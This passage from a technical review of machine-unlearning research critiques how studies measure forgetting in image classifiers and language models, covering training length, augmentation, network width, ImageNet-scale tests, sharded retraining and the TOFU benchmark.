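| Fisher method | 71.8% / 80.9% | 77.1% / 99.4% | 83.6% / 80.4% |

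SCRUB hardly changed the early network, but it lowered the late network's forget accuracy by about 20 points. It also made the late network misclassify a tenth of the images it was supposed to keep.

Liang and Li compare a lightly trained network with a fully fitted one, which is the comparison missing from *MUBox*. It is not a comparison of networks before and after grokking in the usual sense, because the early network had not fitted its training data. Their training curve has a middle stage, in which the network overfits and test accuracy falls, but the comparison skips it. Even the late network is not well trained if judged by generalisation, since its test accuracy is about 12 points below what a ResNet-18 normally reaches.

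Liang and Li report no retrained models for CIFAR-10, so the comparison here is a rough estimate. It assumes that retraining lowers accuracy on the forget set by the generalisation gap, which is 5.5 points for the early network and 19.3 for the late one. Both retrained models would then score about 81% on the forget set. On that assumption, SCRUB moved the early network's forget-set accuracy from 5.5 points above its retrained model's to 4.6 points above, and the late network's from 19.3 points above to about 1 point below.

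The results differ under the score that Zhao and colleagues use, which is 1 when all three accuracies match the retrained model's. SCRUB raised the late network's estimated score from 0.81 to 0.88, while the early network scored about 0.94 with or without it. By this score, the early network was closer to the retrained model, even though SCRUB had removed almost nothing from it.

The Fisher method did best on the late network, with all three accuracies within a point of the estimated retrained model's. This is the clearest sign in the study that unlearning can still work on a fully fitted model. But when Liang and Li drew the forget set at random from all ten classes, the same method reduced retain accuracy to 18%. Gradient ascent also lost most of its selectivity in that test, leaving the late network with 61% accuracy on the forget set and only 67% on the retain set.

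On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, both versions classified nearly every retained image correctly, so they fit the retained data about equally well. Their test accuracies were 89.6% and 92.8%. After gradient ascent, retain accuracy was 29% for the early version and 48% for the late one, and forget accuracy was 12% and 6%. Liang and Li treat lower forget accuracy as better, but their retrained model had a forget accuracy of 84%. Gradient ascent badly damaged both networks, although it damaged the late one less.

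The same retrained model served as the reference for both original models. It classified only 87% of its training images correctly, while both originals classified all of theirs correctly, so its training cannot have matched that of either original.

Some figures in the study are hard to believe. Fine-tuning on the retain set supposedly cut the early CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on that set from 79% to 30% and raised its forget accuracy to 97%. Fine-tuning on the forget set by mistake would produce roughly that result. On 100 classes of ImageNet, fine-tuning supposedly raised the early network's test accuracy from 73% to 99%. The SCRUB results include nothing as implausible, but they need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

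### The direction of the gradients

Liang and Li explain the late network's advantage by the direction of its gradients. Let $g_f$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the average loss on the forget set and the retain set. A small ascent step of size $\eta$ along $g_f$ raises the forget loss by about $\eta\lVert g_f\rVert^2$ and the retain loss by about $\eta\, g_f^\top g_r$. The damage per unit of forgetting is therefore

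$$\frac{g_f^\top g_r}{\lVert g_f\rVert^2} = \frac{\lVert g_r\rVert}{\lVert g_f\rVert}\cos\phi,$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the two gradients. In the early ResNet-18, $\cos\phi$ was 0.999, so a step that raised the loss on the forget set raised it on the retain set as well. In the late network it was 0.426.

This argument is compatible with vanishing gradients. If both gradients shrink 3,000-fold, the ratio stays the same, so a developer needs a larger step but does no more damage per unit of forgetting. Longer training could therefore make a method's published step size too small to be useful and still make the forget set easier to separate from the retain set.

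The evidence for the explanation is correlational. The late network differed from the early one in fit, test accuracy and length of training, and any of these could have changed both the angle and the outcome of unlearning. Liang and Li also propose that a network consists of independent modules and that each example activates a share $p$ of them. The expected $\cos\phi$ is then $p\rho$, where $\rho$ is the similarity of gradients within a module. They assume $\rho = 0.9$ and infer that each example activates about half the modules, but they did not identify any modules to check this.

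### Training past the best point

A method called Forsaken also worked slightly better on more heavily trained networks. In *Learn to Forget*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020) designed it to change the weights until the model's outputs on the forget set resemble its outputs on similar data it has never seen. They added 200 irrelevant images to CIFAR-10, such as skirts labelled as birds, and ran Forsaken at different stages of training, before and after the test loss began to rise. They trained a new membership attack for each stage so the attack always matched the network.

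Liu and colleagues measure the *forgetting rate*, the share of images that the attack identified as training data before unlearning but not after. The rate was a little lower for the less overtrained networks. They suggest that deeper memorisation gives the method more to change. This fits how Forsaken works, because the more confidently a model classifies a skirt as a bird, the further its output is from the target.

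A higher forgetting rate is not always better. In the main version of this test, the attack recognised 176 of the 200 images before unlearning. After Forsaken was applied, it no longer recognised 98.3% of those 176, compared with 94.9% after full retraining. A slightly lower rate on a less overtrained network could therefore be closer to the right result.

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, found that shorter training made unlearning easier. They swapped the labels of 4,000 cat and dog images in CIFAR-10, trained a 110-layer ResNet and then tried to make it forget the swapped images. Before unlearning, the network gave 3,016 of these images the swapped label. A model retrained without them did so for 390, mostly because networks confuse some cats and dogs anyway. Fine-tuning the last 10 layers on the retain set left 1,226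 such errors, and fine-tuning the last 50 left 569.

Goel and colleagues then halved the number of epochs in the original training and used CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels in proportion. With both changes, retraining just the last 10 layers removed almost as much of the confusion as retraining the last 50 layers of the network trained without them.

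Part of this advantage existed before unlearning began, because both changes had greatly reduced how many swapped labels the networks memorised. But before unlearning, all the networks confused cats and dogs in the *test* set about equally often, and afterwards the networks with the changed training confused them less, so something about those networks made the confusion easier to remove. Goel and colleagues also halved the unlearning epochs whenever they used early stopping, which probably put the early-stopped networks at a disadvantage.

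The results for Forsaken and for early stopping conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies measured different quantities. The forgetting rate used for Forsaken measures the share of memorised data removed, while Goel and colleagues counted the errors that were left. Suppose a method removes 90 of 100 memorised images from a heavily trained network and 16 of 20 from a lightly trained one. The share removed is larger for the heavily trained network (90% against 80%), but 10 memorised images remain in it, compared with 4 in the other.

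### Better generalisation

CutMix and early stopping both reduce memorisation, but they had opposite effects on test accuracy. On the CIFAR-10 classes other than cats and dogs, CutMix lowered the test error from the ordinary network's 6.5% to 5.8%, while early stopping raised it to 7.9%. On CIFAR-100, CutMix lowered the error from 32.5% to 27.3%. A network can therefore be better trained, judged by its performance on unseen images, and also easier to unlearn from.

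Falcao and Cordeiro (2025) tested this idea in *Data Augmentation Improves Machine Unlearning* on networks that all fitted their training data almost perfectly. They trained ResNet-18s for 200 epochs with several kinds of augmentation and compared each unlearned model with one retrained with the same augmentation. The table compares ordinary crops and flips alone with crops and flips plus TrivialAugment, which applies random changes such as rotation and altered colours. The forget set was a random 10% of the data. The average gap is the mean absolute difference from the retrained model, in percentage points, across forget accuracy, retain accuracy, test accuracy and a membership inference score.

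| Dataset | Method | Forget-accuracy gap, crops and flips | Forget-accuracy gap, TrivialAugment added | Average gap, crops and flips | Average gap, TrivialAugment added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuning | +3.7 | +1.8 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | SalUn | +1.5 | +0.1 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random relabelling | 0.0 | −1.7 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fine-tuning | +22.7 | +12.8 | 15.6 | 10.3 |
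| CIFAR-100 | SalUn | −29.9 | −4.7 | 19.2 | 7.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Random relabelling | −40.5 | −12.6 | 22.7 | 11.5 |

On CIFAR-100, TrivialAugment brought all three methods much closer to retraining. Falcao and Cordeiro state that it cut SalUn's average gap by 40%, but the reduction calculated from their figures is 59%. On CIFAR-10, where the gaps were already small, TrivialAugment helped fine-tuning but made the two relabelling methods worse, mainly because they lost more accuracy on the retain and test sets.

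The fine-tuning results look like a direct example of the vanishing-gradient problem. With crops and flips, the retrained CIFAR-100 model misclassified 25.3% of the forgotten images, so the gap without unlearning would be about +25. Fine-tuning reduced it by less than three points. With TrivialAugment, the gap without unlearning was about +23, and fine-tuning reduced it by ten points.

Falcao and Cordeiro attribute the improvement to reduced memorisation. Another possible cause is that they also used the augmentation during unlearning. A network can classify every plain training image correctly and still make errors on rotated or recoloured copies, and those errors produce gradients. Fine-tuning on altered copies may therefore have worked better because there was more error to correct. Training the original model with crops and flips, then adding TrivialAugment only during unlearning, would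 test this.

### Wider networks

A network's fit also depends on its size. In *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, Alon and Dar (2025) varied the number of channels in each layer from 2% to 100% of the standard number. They classed networks with a training error below 0.1% as overparameterised and those above 10% as underparameterised. They tested ResNets at 21 widths on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, and retrained a reference model at each width.

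They also tuned every method again for each width, which *MUBox* mostly did not do for its networks. For each candidate setting, they computed

$$S = (1-\lambda)\,S_{\text{goal}} + \lambda\,S_{\text{util}}$$

and kept the setting with the lowest $S$. Here $S_{\text{util}}$ is the increase in error on held-out images, and $\lambda$ determines how much that increase counts. When the goal was privacy, $S_{\text{goal}}$ was the difference between the average loss on the forget set and on unseen images of the same classes. When the goal was to remove the influence of biased examples, a higher error on the forget set lowered $S_{\text{goal}}$.

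For both goals, most methods made larger improvements on the fully fitted networks, usually with a reasonable loss of test accuracy. Some of the narrowest networks also scored well on privacy after unlearning. Alon and Dar explain that these networks were already hard to attack before unlearning, so the methods only had to preserve that privacy.

Sparse fine-tuning was an exception. It failed to remove bias from the fully fitted networks, while the four methods that use the forget set succeeded. Sparse fine-tuning trains only on the retain set, and Block and colleagues pointed out that a fully fitted network already minimises the loss on that set.

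Alon and Dar mapped each network's predictions on artificial images between and around real training images to see where the unlearning methods had changed its behaviour. In the wide networks, most of the changes were close to the forgotten images. Narrow networks have fewer weights to adjust, so correcting one region tends to disturb others.

The measures somewhat favour these results. The privacy tuning equalises average losses, and the population attack used to judge the outcome also relies only on losses. For bias removal, more errors on the forget set always count as better, even if a retrained model would classify many of those images correctly. The study therefore shows that fully fitted networks are easy to change selectively, but not that the changed networks match retrained ones.

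### Order and examples in language models

The order of training can matter as well as its amount, so two models with equal amounts of training on the same data could still respond differently to unlearning. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes experiments on Llama and Qwen language models with 1 to 14 billion weights. The models went through the same training stages in different orders, and then the same unlearning methods, including gradient ascent. The drop in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varied by over 20% between orders. The paper also argues that a method that ignores training order cannot match retraining in every case.

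Liang and Li also tested a language model, Phi-1.5, but compared different examples rather than different amounts of training. They trained it for 100 epochs on questions and answers about invented authors. They called an answer "locally grokked" if its loss barely fell after epoch 20, so the term refers to answers the model learned early, the reverse of its usual meaning. They then applied gradient ascent to 50 answers learned early and 50 learned late, and measured how easily the model could still reproduce them, with lower scores meaning better forgetting. The score fell from 0.597 to 0.344 for the answers learned early and only to 0.518 for those learned late. This suggests that answers that take many repetitions to learn are also harder to remove, but it doesn't show how more training would affect the same answer.

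### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the unlearning methods. On the fully fitted CIFAR-100 networks, the relabelling methods created new training error by changing the labels, and they altered the network too much. Fine-tuning stalled on these networks until the augmentation was made stronger.

The Fisher method's results can depend heavily on how it is implemented. Goel and colleagues applied the original version to a network trained with their standard recipe and got nearly random predictions. On a network trained with the recipe used by the method's designers, which had ten points more test error, it left the predictions mostly intact but did not forget the class it was supposed to remove. Liang and Li's version gave an almost ideal result on one fully fitted network and near-random predictions on others. The amount of noise each version added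 could explain all of these outcomes.

None of these studies tested Unrolling, First-order or Second-order, the three methods that failed at random-sample forgetting in *MUBox*. The most similar method they tested was gradient ascent, which lowered the late ResNet-18's forget accuracy from 100% to 71% over repeated steps. A single step at a published step size could still fail, so these experiments neither confirm nor refute Li and colleagues' explanation.

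The kind of training matters too, because different choices that can all produce a "well-trained" model may affect unlearning differently. Training for longer without augmentation deepens memorisation, which leaves more to remove. CutMix and stronger augmentation reduce memorisation while improving test accuracy. A wider network can fit every image while changing its predictions locally.

### What a decisive experiment would vary

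Most of these studies changed fit, test accuracy and length of training together. A decisive experiment would separate them, and would need only one architecture and one dataset. Experimenters would train networks for three lengths of time, each with a complete step-size schedule, so that one has not fitted its training data, one has only just fitted it and one has stayed fitted for hundreds of epochs. Training each network with and without augmentation would give pairs with the same fit but different test accuracy.

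Each original network would need its own retrained networks, with the same recipe and length of training. With ten random starting points and two forget sets, one random and one highly memorised, the six combinations would require 60 original and 120 retrained networks. The total of 180 is about a third of the 519 that Alon and Dar trained.

The methods should include the three that failed in *MUBox*, each run with its published settings and again with settings tuned for each network. If First-order worked on the unfitted network but needed a much larger step on the fitted ones, small gradients would be the likely cause. If no step size worked on the fitted networks, the direction of the update would be the problem. The experimenters would also have to vary the augmentation during unlearning separately from that in the original training, and report the gap before and after unlearning.

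## Do results from small image datasets hold at realistic data sizes?

Most of the image experiments described so far used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet, which have between 50,000 and 100,000 training images. Papers on new methods, such as *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) and *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026), still rely on these three datasets. So does *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026), which examines the internal representations of unlearned networks. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) lists eight earlier papers, none of which used more than about 110,000 images. Kim, Cha and Kim ran that paper's own tests on ImageNet-1K, which has 1.28 million training images.

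### What changes with size

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training set | 50,000 | 10 | 5,000 |
| CIFAR-100, training set | 50,000 | 100 | 500 |
| TinyImageNet, training set | 100,000 | 200 | 500 |
| ImageNet-1K, training set | 1,281,167 | 1,000 | about 1,280 |
| ImageNet-1K, validation set | 50,000 | 1,000 | 50 |

ImageNet-1K has 26 times as many training images as CIFAR-10 but only a quarter as many per class. Because ImageNet-1K has 1,000 classes, a forgotten class also tends to resemble some of the retained ones. For example, a network retrained without one breed of dog still learns about dogs from the other breeds.

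A network trained on this much data may not fit all of it. Kim and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained for 182 epochs, which correctly classifies about 80% of its training images and 76% of its test images. This is normal for the architecture, since the ResNet-50 that Bourtoule and colleagues trained on ImageNet reached 76.15%. But the accuracies are also similar to those of the lightly trained CIFAR-10 network in Liang and Li's study.

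The ResNet-50 misclassifies a fifth of its training images, and those images still produce large gradients. The vanishing-gradient hypothesis therefore applies poorly to this network, even though few people would call it badly trained. Its generalisation gap is also only three to four points, which would make it hard to detect a failure to forget a random sample.

The forget set's share of the data mainly affects how long unlearning takes relative to retraining. A random 10% of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images, which would be 0.4% of ImageNet. As the dataset grows, methods that use only the forget set become faster relative to retraining, but methods that go through the retain set do not. In one test by Kim and colleagues, a forget-set-only method took 30 minutes, fine-tuning on the retain set took 20 hours, and retraining took 78 hours.

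Such a long retraining time limits how carefully anyone can test a method. Hayes and colleagues trained 256 networks for their per-example attack. At 78 hours each, training that many would take more than two years on a single graphics card.

To save time, many large experiments start from pre-trained weights, which can compromise the retrained model used as a reference. Kim and colleagues also tested two newer architectures, ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T, starting from weights pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. ImageNet-1K was drawn from that collection, so a model "retrained" from these weights has probably already learned something about the forgotten classes.

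Pre-training can also make the do-nothing baseline, which leaves the original model unchanged, look better. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou, 2026) used forget sets that mixed images with low, medium and high estimated memorisation. On CIFAR-10, a retrained ResNet-18 classified about 50% of its forget set correctly, while a pre-trained vision transformer (which processes an image as a sequence of patches) classified 94% correctly after retraining. The gap in forget-set accuracy between the original and retrained models is therefore at most six points for the transformer, compared with up to about 50 for the ResNet. On CIFAR-100, the transformer's advantage mostly disappeared, because the retrained models' accuracies were closer, at 64% for a ResNet-50 and 69% for the transformer.

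### Removing a hundred ImageNet classes

Kim and colleagues removed 100, 200 or 300 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes at once. They chose the classes either at random or for their similarity to the classes of a second dataset, such as CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Removing bird-like classes leaves few related classes from which a retrained network could learn about birds.

They compared the networks' internal *features* as well as their answers. Features are the numbers that a network computes for an image just before its final layer turns them into class scores. To compare two networks, they used *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). The tester runs the same $n$ images through both networks and records, for each network, how similar its features are for every pair of images. This gives two $n \times n$ tables, $K$ and $L$. After centring them (subtracting row and column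 averages) to get $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$, the standard formula is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\tilde L_{ij}^2}}.$$

The result is 1 if each pair of images is as similar in one network as in the other, and near 0 if the two networks' similarities are unrelated. Comparing pairs of images avoids having to match individual features, which differ between training runs.

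The other measure, *k-nearest-neighbour accuracy*, tests how useful the features are for a new task. The tester labels each new photograph by a vote among the five labelled photographs with the most similar features.

The table shows results for the ResNet-50 with 100 classes removed. The first three columns of figures are for random classes, with CKA multiplied by 100 and averaged over three datasets. The last two give nearest-neighbour accuracy on the bird photographs. Pseudo-labelling gives each forgotten image the label of the retained class to which the original model assigns the highest probability. DUCK moves a forgotten image's features towards the average of the nearest wrong class, and contrastive unlearning pushes the features of forgotten and retained images apart.

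| Model | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | CKA with retrained model | Bird accuracy, random classes removed | Bird accuracy, bird-like classes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.0% | 76.0% | 100 | 36.9% | 23.9% |
| Original | 79.2% | 80.1% | 84.6 | 43.4% | 43.4% |
| Pseudo-labelling | 1.0% | 79.5% | 86.9 | 43.3% | 37.3% |
| DUCK | 0.9% | 74.6% | 86.3 | 39.0% | 33.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 9.9% | 79.5% | 82.2 | 39.0% | 34.5% |
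| Contrastive unlearning | 2.1% | 73.9% | 79.2 | 33.9% | 13.7% |
| SCRUB | 1.1% | 67.3% | 61.8 | 42.2% | 5.3% |
| SalUn | 10.4% | 19.7% | 8.7 | 8.0% | 3.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.5% | 11.4% | 9.4 | 10.4% | 3.0% |
| Random relabelling | 6.3% | 14.3% | 5.6 | 8.0% | 4.6% |

Pseudo-labelling and DUCK did best overall. Their accuracies were close to the retrained model's, but unlearning made their features only slightly more similar to that model's. The original model already had a CKA of 84.6 with the retrained model, and pseudo-labelling raised this by only 2.3 points. Every unlearned model was more similar to the original than to the retrained model.

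Kim and colleagues suggest that the methods take a shortcut by changing mainly the final layer. When they restricted the methods to that layer, most of the resulting models had features and accuracies similar to those obtained when the whole network could change. This explanation is plausible for class forgetting, because a network can stop predicting a class without losing the features it used to recognize that class.

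The CKA comparison also needs a baseline score between two independently retrained models. Networks trained on the same data from different random starting points differ somewhat, so even perfect unlearning wouldn't normally give a CKA of 100 with one particular retrained model. The retrained model scores 100 in the table because it is compared with itself. If two independently retrained models had a CKA of about 87, pseudo-labelling would already be as close to the retrained model as a second retrained model is. Some extra similarity between an unlearned model and the original is also unsurprising, because unlearning starts from the original's weights.

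The bird photographs provide stronger evidence, because nearest-neighbour accuracy doesn't require two networks to have matching features. Retraining without the bird-like classes lowered bird accuracy by 19.5 points. Pseudo-labelling lowered it by only 6.1 points and DUCK by 9.8, although their accuracies on the forgotten classes fell to 0.7% and 6.8% respectively. With 300 classes removed, bird accuracy was 14.0% for the retrained model, 35.8% for pseudo-labelling and 32.7% for DUCK. After either method, the network's features therefore kept much of its ability to tell birds apart, and someone with a few labelled photographs could use it.

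Kim and colleagues also combine the two feature measures into one score by multiplying the average CKA by one minus the average difference in nearest-neighbour accuracy. When random classes are removed, DUCK scores highest at 0.85, followed by pseudo-labelling at 0.84, fine-tuning at 0.81 and contrastive unlearning at 0.78. The paper doesn't give this score for the original model, but the paper's figures imply 0.81, which means that a model with no unlearning scores nearly as well as the best method.

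These tests cover only the forgetting of whole classes. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that CKA is not sensitive enough to show whether a network has forgotten a single image.

### Why some methods collapsed

Random relabelling and SalUn did well in the same study's CIFAR-10 tests but ruined the ImageNet network. The published settings are unlikely to be the cause, because Kim and colleagues searched for new learning rates and epoch counts. They ran both methods without any retained data, which may have contributed. But pseudo-labelling also used none and kept retain accuracy at 79.5%, so the choice of labels evidently matters. Training on about 128,000 randomly labelled images pushes the network towards arbitrary predictions, while a plausible wrong label, such as a similar breed of dog, requires a much smaller change.

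SCRUB's retain accuracy fell to 3.5% in the test with bird-like classes. This failure is harder to interpret because Kim and colleagues reused settings they had tuned on random classes.

Fine-tuning left a forget accuracy of 9.9% on the ResNet-50, 63.4% on Swin-T and 79.4% on ConvNeXt-T. The retrained versions of these networks classified 76%, 90% and 93% of their training images correctly, so fine-tuning removed less from the architectures that fit their training data more closely. The vanishing-gradient argument predicts this order. But the ResNet-50 also differed from the other two in its optimiser, its number of epochs and its lack of pre-trained weights, so comparing these three networks can't establish whether closeness of fit caused the difference.

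### ImageNet tests with about 50,000 images

An unlearning test on ImageNet can use far fewer than 1.28 million images. Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou took transformers pre-trained on the ImageNet-1K training set and used the 50,000 validation images as new data, with 3,000 to forget and 47,000 to retain. This dataset is no larger than CIFAR-10, although its images are more detailed and it has 100 times as many classes, with about 47 retained images in each. The networks had already learned these classes in pre-training, so the unlearning methods only had to remove what the 3,000 images had added.

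The score is the one Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues used for their forget sets, but on ImageNet it has no separate term for test images. Each method processed the images in three groups, from least to most memorised, which usually improves results. LetheViT is a method designed for vision transformers.

| Method | Swin-Small, CIFAR-10 | Swin-Small, ImageNet validation set | Swin-Base, ImageNet validation set | ViT-Base, ImageNet validation set |
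|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.886 | – | – | – |
| Fine-tuning | 0.921 | 0.780 | 0.808 | 0.843 |
| Negative Gradient Plus | 0.944 | 0.819 | 0.837 | 0.842 |
| SalUn | 0.950 | 0.743 | 0.746 | 0.773 |
| LetheViT | – | 0.733 | 0.752 | 0.773 |

Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou conclude that simple fine-tuning and gradient methods remain effective on larger data, while SalUn falls behind. On ImageNet, the two simple methods led on all three networks. But on CIFAR-10, SalUn had the highest score on the same Swin-Small architecture. It did poorly there only when membership inference replaced forget accuracy in the score, which then fell to 0.568.

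It is hard to judge whether the methods are "effective" on ImageNet without a score for doing nothing. The retrained Swin-Small classified 69.4% of the forget set correctly. Assuming the original model did equally well on the retained images, doing nothing would score 0.694 if the original classified the whole forget set correctly, and every method would improve on that. If the original classified only 90% of the forget set correctly, doing nothing would score 0.794, higher than every method except Negative Gradient Plus.

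The 47,000 retained images also served as the test set, so a method's score would not drop if it made the network overfit to those images and perform worse on new photographs.

*LoTUS* (Spartalis, Semertzidis et al., 2025) used a vision transformer trained on about 1.2 million ImageNet images. Each method had to forget 5,000 of them, about five per class, with only 45,000 others as the retain set. The small retain set simulates a company that can no longer access most of its training data, and it limits fine-tuning to less than 4% of the original training images.

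With no retrained model available, they needed a different reference. They compared the unlearned model's outputs on the forget set with the original model's outputs on unseen images, since a retrained model should treat both kinds of image alike. Their measure, *Retrain-Free Jensen–Shannon Divergence*, is

$$\text{RF-JSD} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\left[\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(P_c \,\|\, M_c) + \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(Q_c \,\|\, M_c)\right], \qquad M_c = \tfrac12(P_c+Q_c).$$

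$P_c$ is the unlearned model's average output for forgotten images of class $c$, and $Q_c$ is the original model's average output for unseen images of that class. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The ideal score is zero. In experiments where a retrained model was available, the measure correlated at 0.92 with a direct comparison of the unlearned and retrained models' outputs.

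LoTUS, the method that Spartalis and colleagues propose, trains a copy of the original model to imitate less confident versions of the original's outputs on the forget set. A temperature $\tau$ controls how much less confident:

$$\tau = \exp\big(\alpha\,[\text{forget accuracy of the copy} - \text{accuracy of the original on unseen images}]\big).$$

While the copy is too accurate on the forget set, $\tau$ is above 1 and spreads the probabilities more evenly. If the copy becomes too inaccurate, $\tau$ drops below 1 and sharpens them again. Random noise also changes some of the answers.

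On ImageNet, the original model scored 1.22 before any unlearning (all scores are multiplied by 10,000). LoTUS improved this to 1.11, but none of the other eight methods improved on the original score. Selective Synaptic Dampening scored 1.23, SCRUB 1.24, random relabelling 1.80, SalUn 1.83 and fine-tuning 2.22. LoTUS also reduced the accuracy of a membership attack from 0.71 to 0.61, while fine-tuning raised it to 0.78, perhaps because the network overfitted to the small retain set.

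The comparison favours LoTUS in two ways. First, LoTUS adjusts its copy of the model using the original model's accuracy on unseen images, and the measure uses the original model's outputs on unseen images as its target. Second, the other methods ran with settings from their original papers, which were mostly chosen for smaller datasets.

RF-JSD can also mislead in other cases. If fine-tuning makes a network more confident about *every* image, the network's RF-JSD score gets worse even if it treats forgotten and unseen images alike. The measure also averages over each class, so it can miss one strongly memorised image among several ordinary ones. With only five forgotten images per class, even a properly retrained model would probably score above zero by chance.

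SalUn's results also depended heavily on the set-up. Retain accuracy fell to about 20% when Kim and colleagues tested SalUn without retained data, but was 95% when Spartalis and colleagues tested it with 45,000 retained images. The size of ImageNet alone therefore can't explain the drop in the first test.

### Sharded retraining on small data

Small datasets can also make a method look worse than it would at a realistic size. SISA is especially prone to this because each of its networks is trained on a single shard. *MUBox* used five shards for every dataset. On CIFAR-10, each shard had 1,000 images per class, and SISA was nine points less accurate than an ordinary network. The TinyImageNet subset has only 500 images per class, so each shard had 100. A network trained from random weights on so few examples will generalise badly, and a vote among five such networks can only partly make up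 for it.

A larger dataset helps only if it has more images *per class*. Bourtoule and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the number of examples per class in each shard, and their results fit this explanation. With 20 shards, SVHN's roughly 600,000 images leave about 3,000 per class in each shard, and SISA lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. ImageNet leaves only about 64, and SISA lost more than 19 points of top-5 accuracy. Digits are also easier to learn than 1,000 kinds of object, which may explain part of the difference, but the ImageNet result still shows that having a million images does not prevent a large loss of accuracy.

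Averaging the networks' full outputs, instead of counting one vote from each, recovers some of the lost accuracy. When Bourtoule and colleagues did this on ImageNet, top-1 accuracy rose by 1.68 points on average and top-5 accuracy by 4.37 points. Starting from pre-trained weights helped far more, reducing the accuracy loss on complex tasks to about two points. With pre-trained weights, however, SISA remains exact only if nobody can demand deletion of the pre-training data.

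The number of deletions in *MUBox* was also unfavourable to SISA. Bourtoule and colleagues calculate that if $K$ requests arrive together and fall at random on $S$ equal shards of a dataset with $N$ examples, the expected number of examples to retrain on is

$$N\left[1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{S}\right)^{K}\right]-K.$$

With 50,000 images, five shards and 1,000 deletions, practically every shard is affected, so sharding requires retraining on 49,000 images, as many as full retraining. Li and colleagues measured a running time of 96.5% of full retraining. Their forget set was 2% of the data, whereas Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saves the most time when requests cover less than 0.075%.

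More data per class would help here too, because a developer could create more shards without making them too small. For 20 simultaneous requests, a developer would expect to retrain on about 64% of the dataset with 20 shards but less than 10% with 200. In *MUBox*, each CIFAR-10 shard had 1,000 images per class. Giving each of 200 shards that many would require 200,000 images per class, about 156 times as many as ImageNet-1K has.

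## Is a language model fine-tuned on invented facts a fair stand-in for a pre-trained one?

A language model fine-tuned on invented facts is a reasonable stand-in for one that a company has customised with private records. It is a weaker stand-in for a model that learned about someone in *pre-training*, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text, mostly from the web. A fact may appear in that text once or thousands of times, in many wordings and mixed with other facts. Some of these differences make pre-trained knowledge harder to remove than fine-tuned knowledge, and others may make it easier.

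### How TOFU works

The widely used benchmark TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) is built on invented facts. To build it, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. In a trial run, GPT-4 gave most of the authors birth years in the 1970s and often used words like "echoes" and "whispers" in their book titles. For the final version, the researchers therefore chose details such as birthplace, birth year and genre themselves, and took words for the titles from real books.

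They then fine-tuned two pre-trained models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 question-answer pairs for five epochs. ROUGE-L, a score for how much of the correct answer appears in the model's answer, rose from 0.36 to 0.98 for Llama and from 0.44 to 0.87 for Phi.

The forget set is everything about 2, 10 or 20 of the 200 invented authors. The tester makes the retrained model by fine-tuning the same pre-trained model on only the other authors. The tester doesn't need to repeat the pre-training, because its data cannot have included authors who didn't exist. Fine-tuning on all 200 takes only about 625 steps, so making the retrained model takes little compute.

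TOFU compares the unlearned and retrained models by their *truth ratio* on each question $q$ in the forget set:

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w \in W} P(w \mid q)^{1/|w|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

Here $\tilde a$ is a reworded version of the correct answer, $W$ is a set of five wrong answers in the same style, and the exponents adjust for the length of each answer. A model that has learned the answer has a low ratio. The tester collects the ratios from both models and applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could have come from the same distribution. The resulting p-value is called the *forget quality*, and a value below 0.05 means the two models are distinguishable. Maini and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on 90% and 95% of the authors, testing them on authors left out of both training sets, and got a p-value of 0.87. A high value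 is expected here because neither model had learned the facts.

TOFU tested four simple methods, and none reached a forget quality of 0.05 when forgetting two invented authors. Some reached it with larger forget sets, but they ruined the model. A model that produces gibberish can get a high forget quality because it assigns equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers. TOFU therefore also scores the model on the remaining invented authors, on real authors and on general facts.

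These extra scores show how far the damage spreads. Maini and colleagues used gradient ascent on ten invented authors while training normally on the others. Performance fell sharply on those other invented authors, less on real authors, and hardly at all on general facts. In this test, the invented facts were evidently tied more closely to one another than to what the model had learned in pre-training.

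### What a pre-trained model remembers

The image classifiers in earlier sections trained on every image dozens or hundreds of times, so their training accuracy fairly summarized how well they had learned their data. A language model may train on most of its text only once, while widely known facts appear many times. It can predict new text very well and still retain little of any particular page.

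For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained a family of open language models with 1 or 8 billion weights on 100 or 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They took book passages, biographies and exam questions and randomly assigned each one to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the pre-training data. They then ran four membership inference attacks, using the texts assigned to appear 0 times as the unseen examples.

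The table shows the best attack's score on the largest model. The score is the probability that the attack ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Inserted text | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
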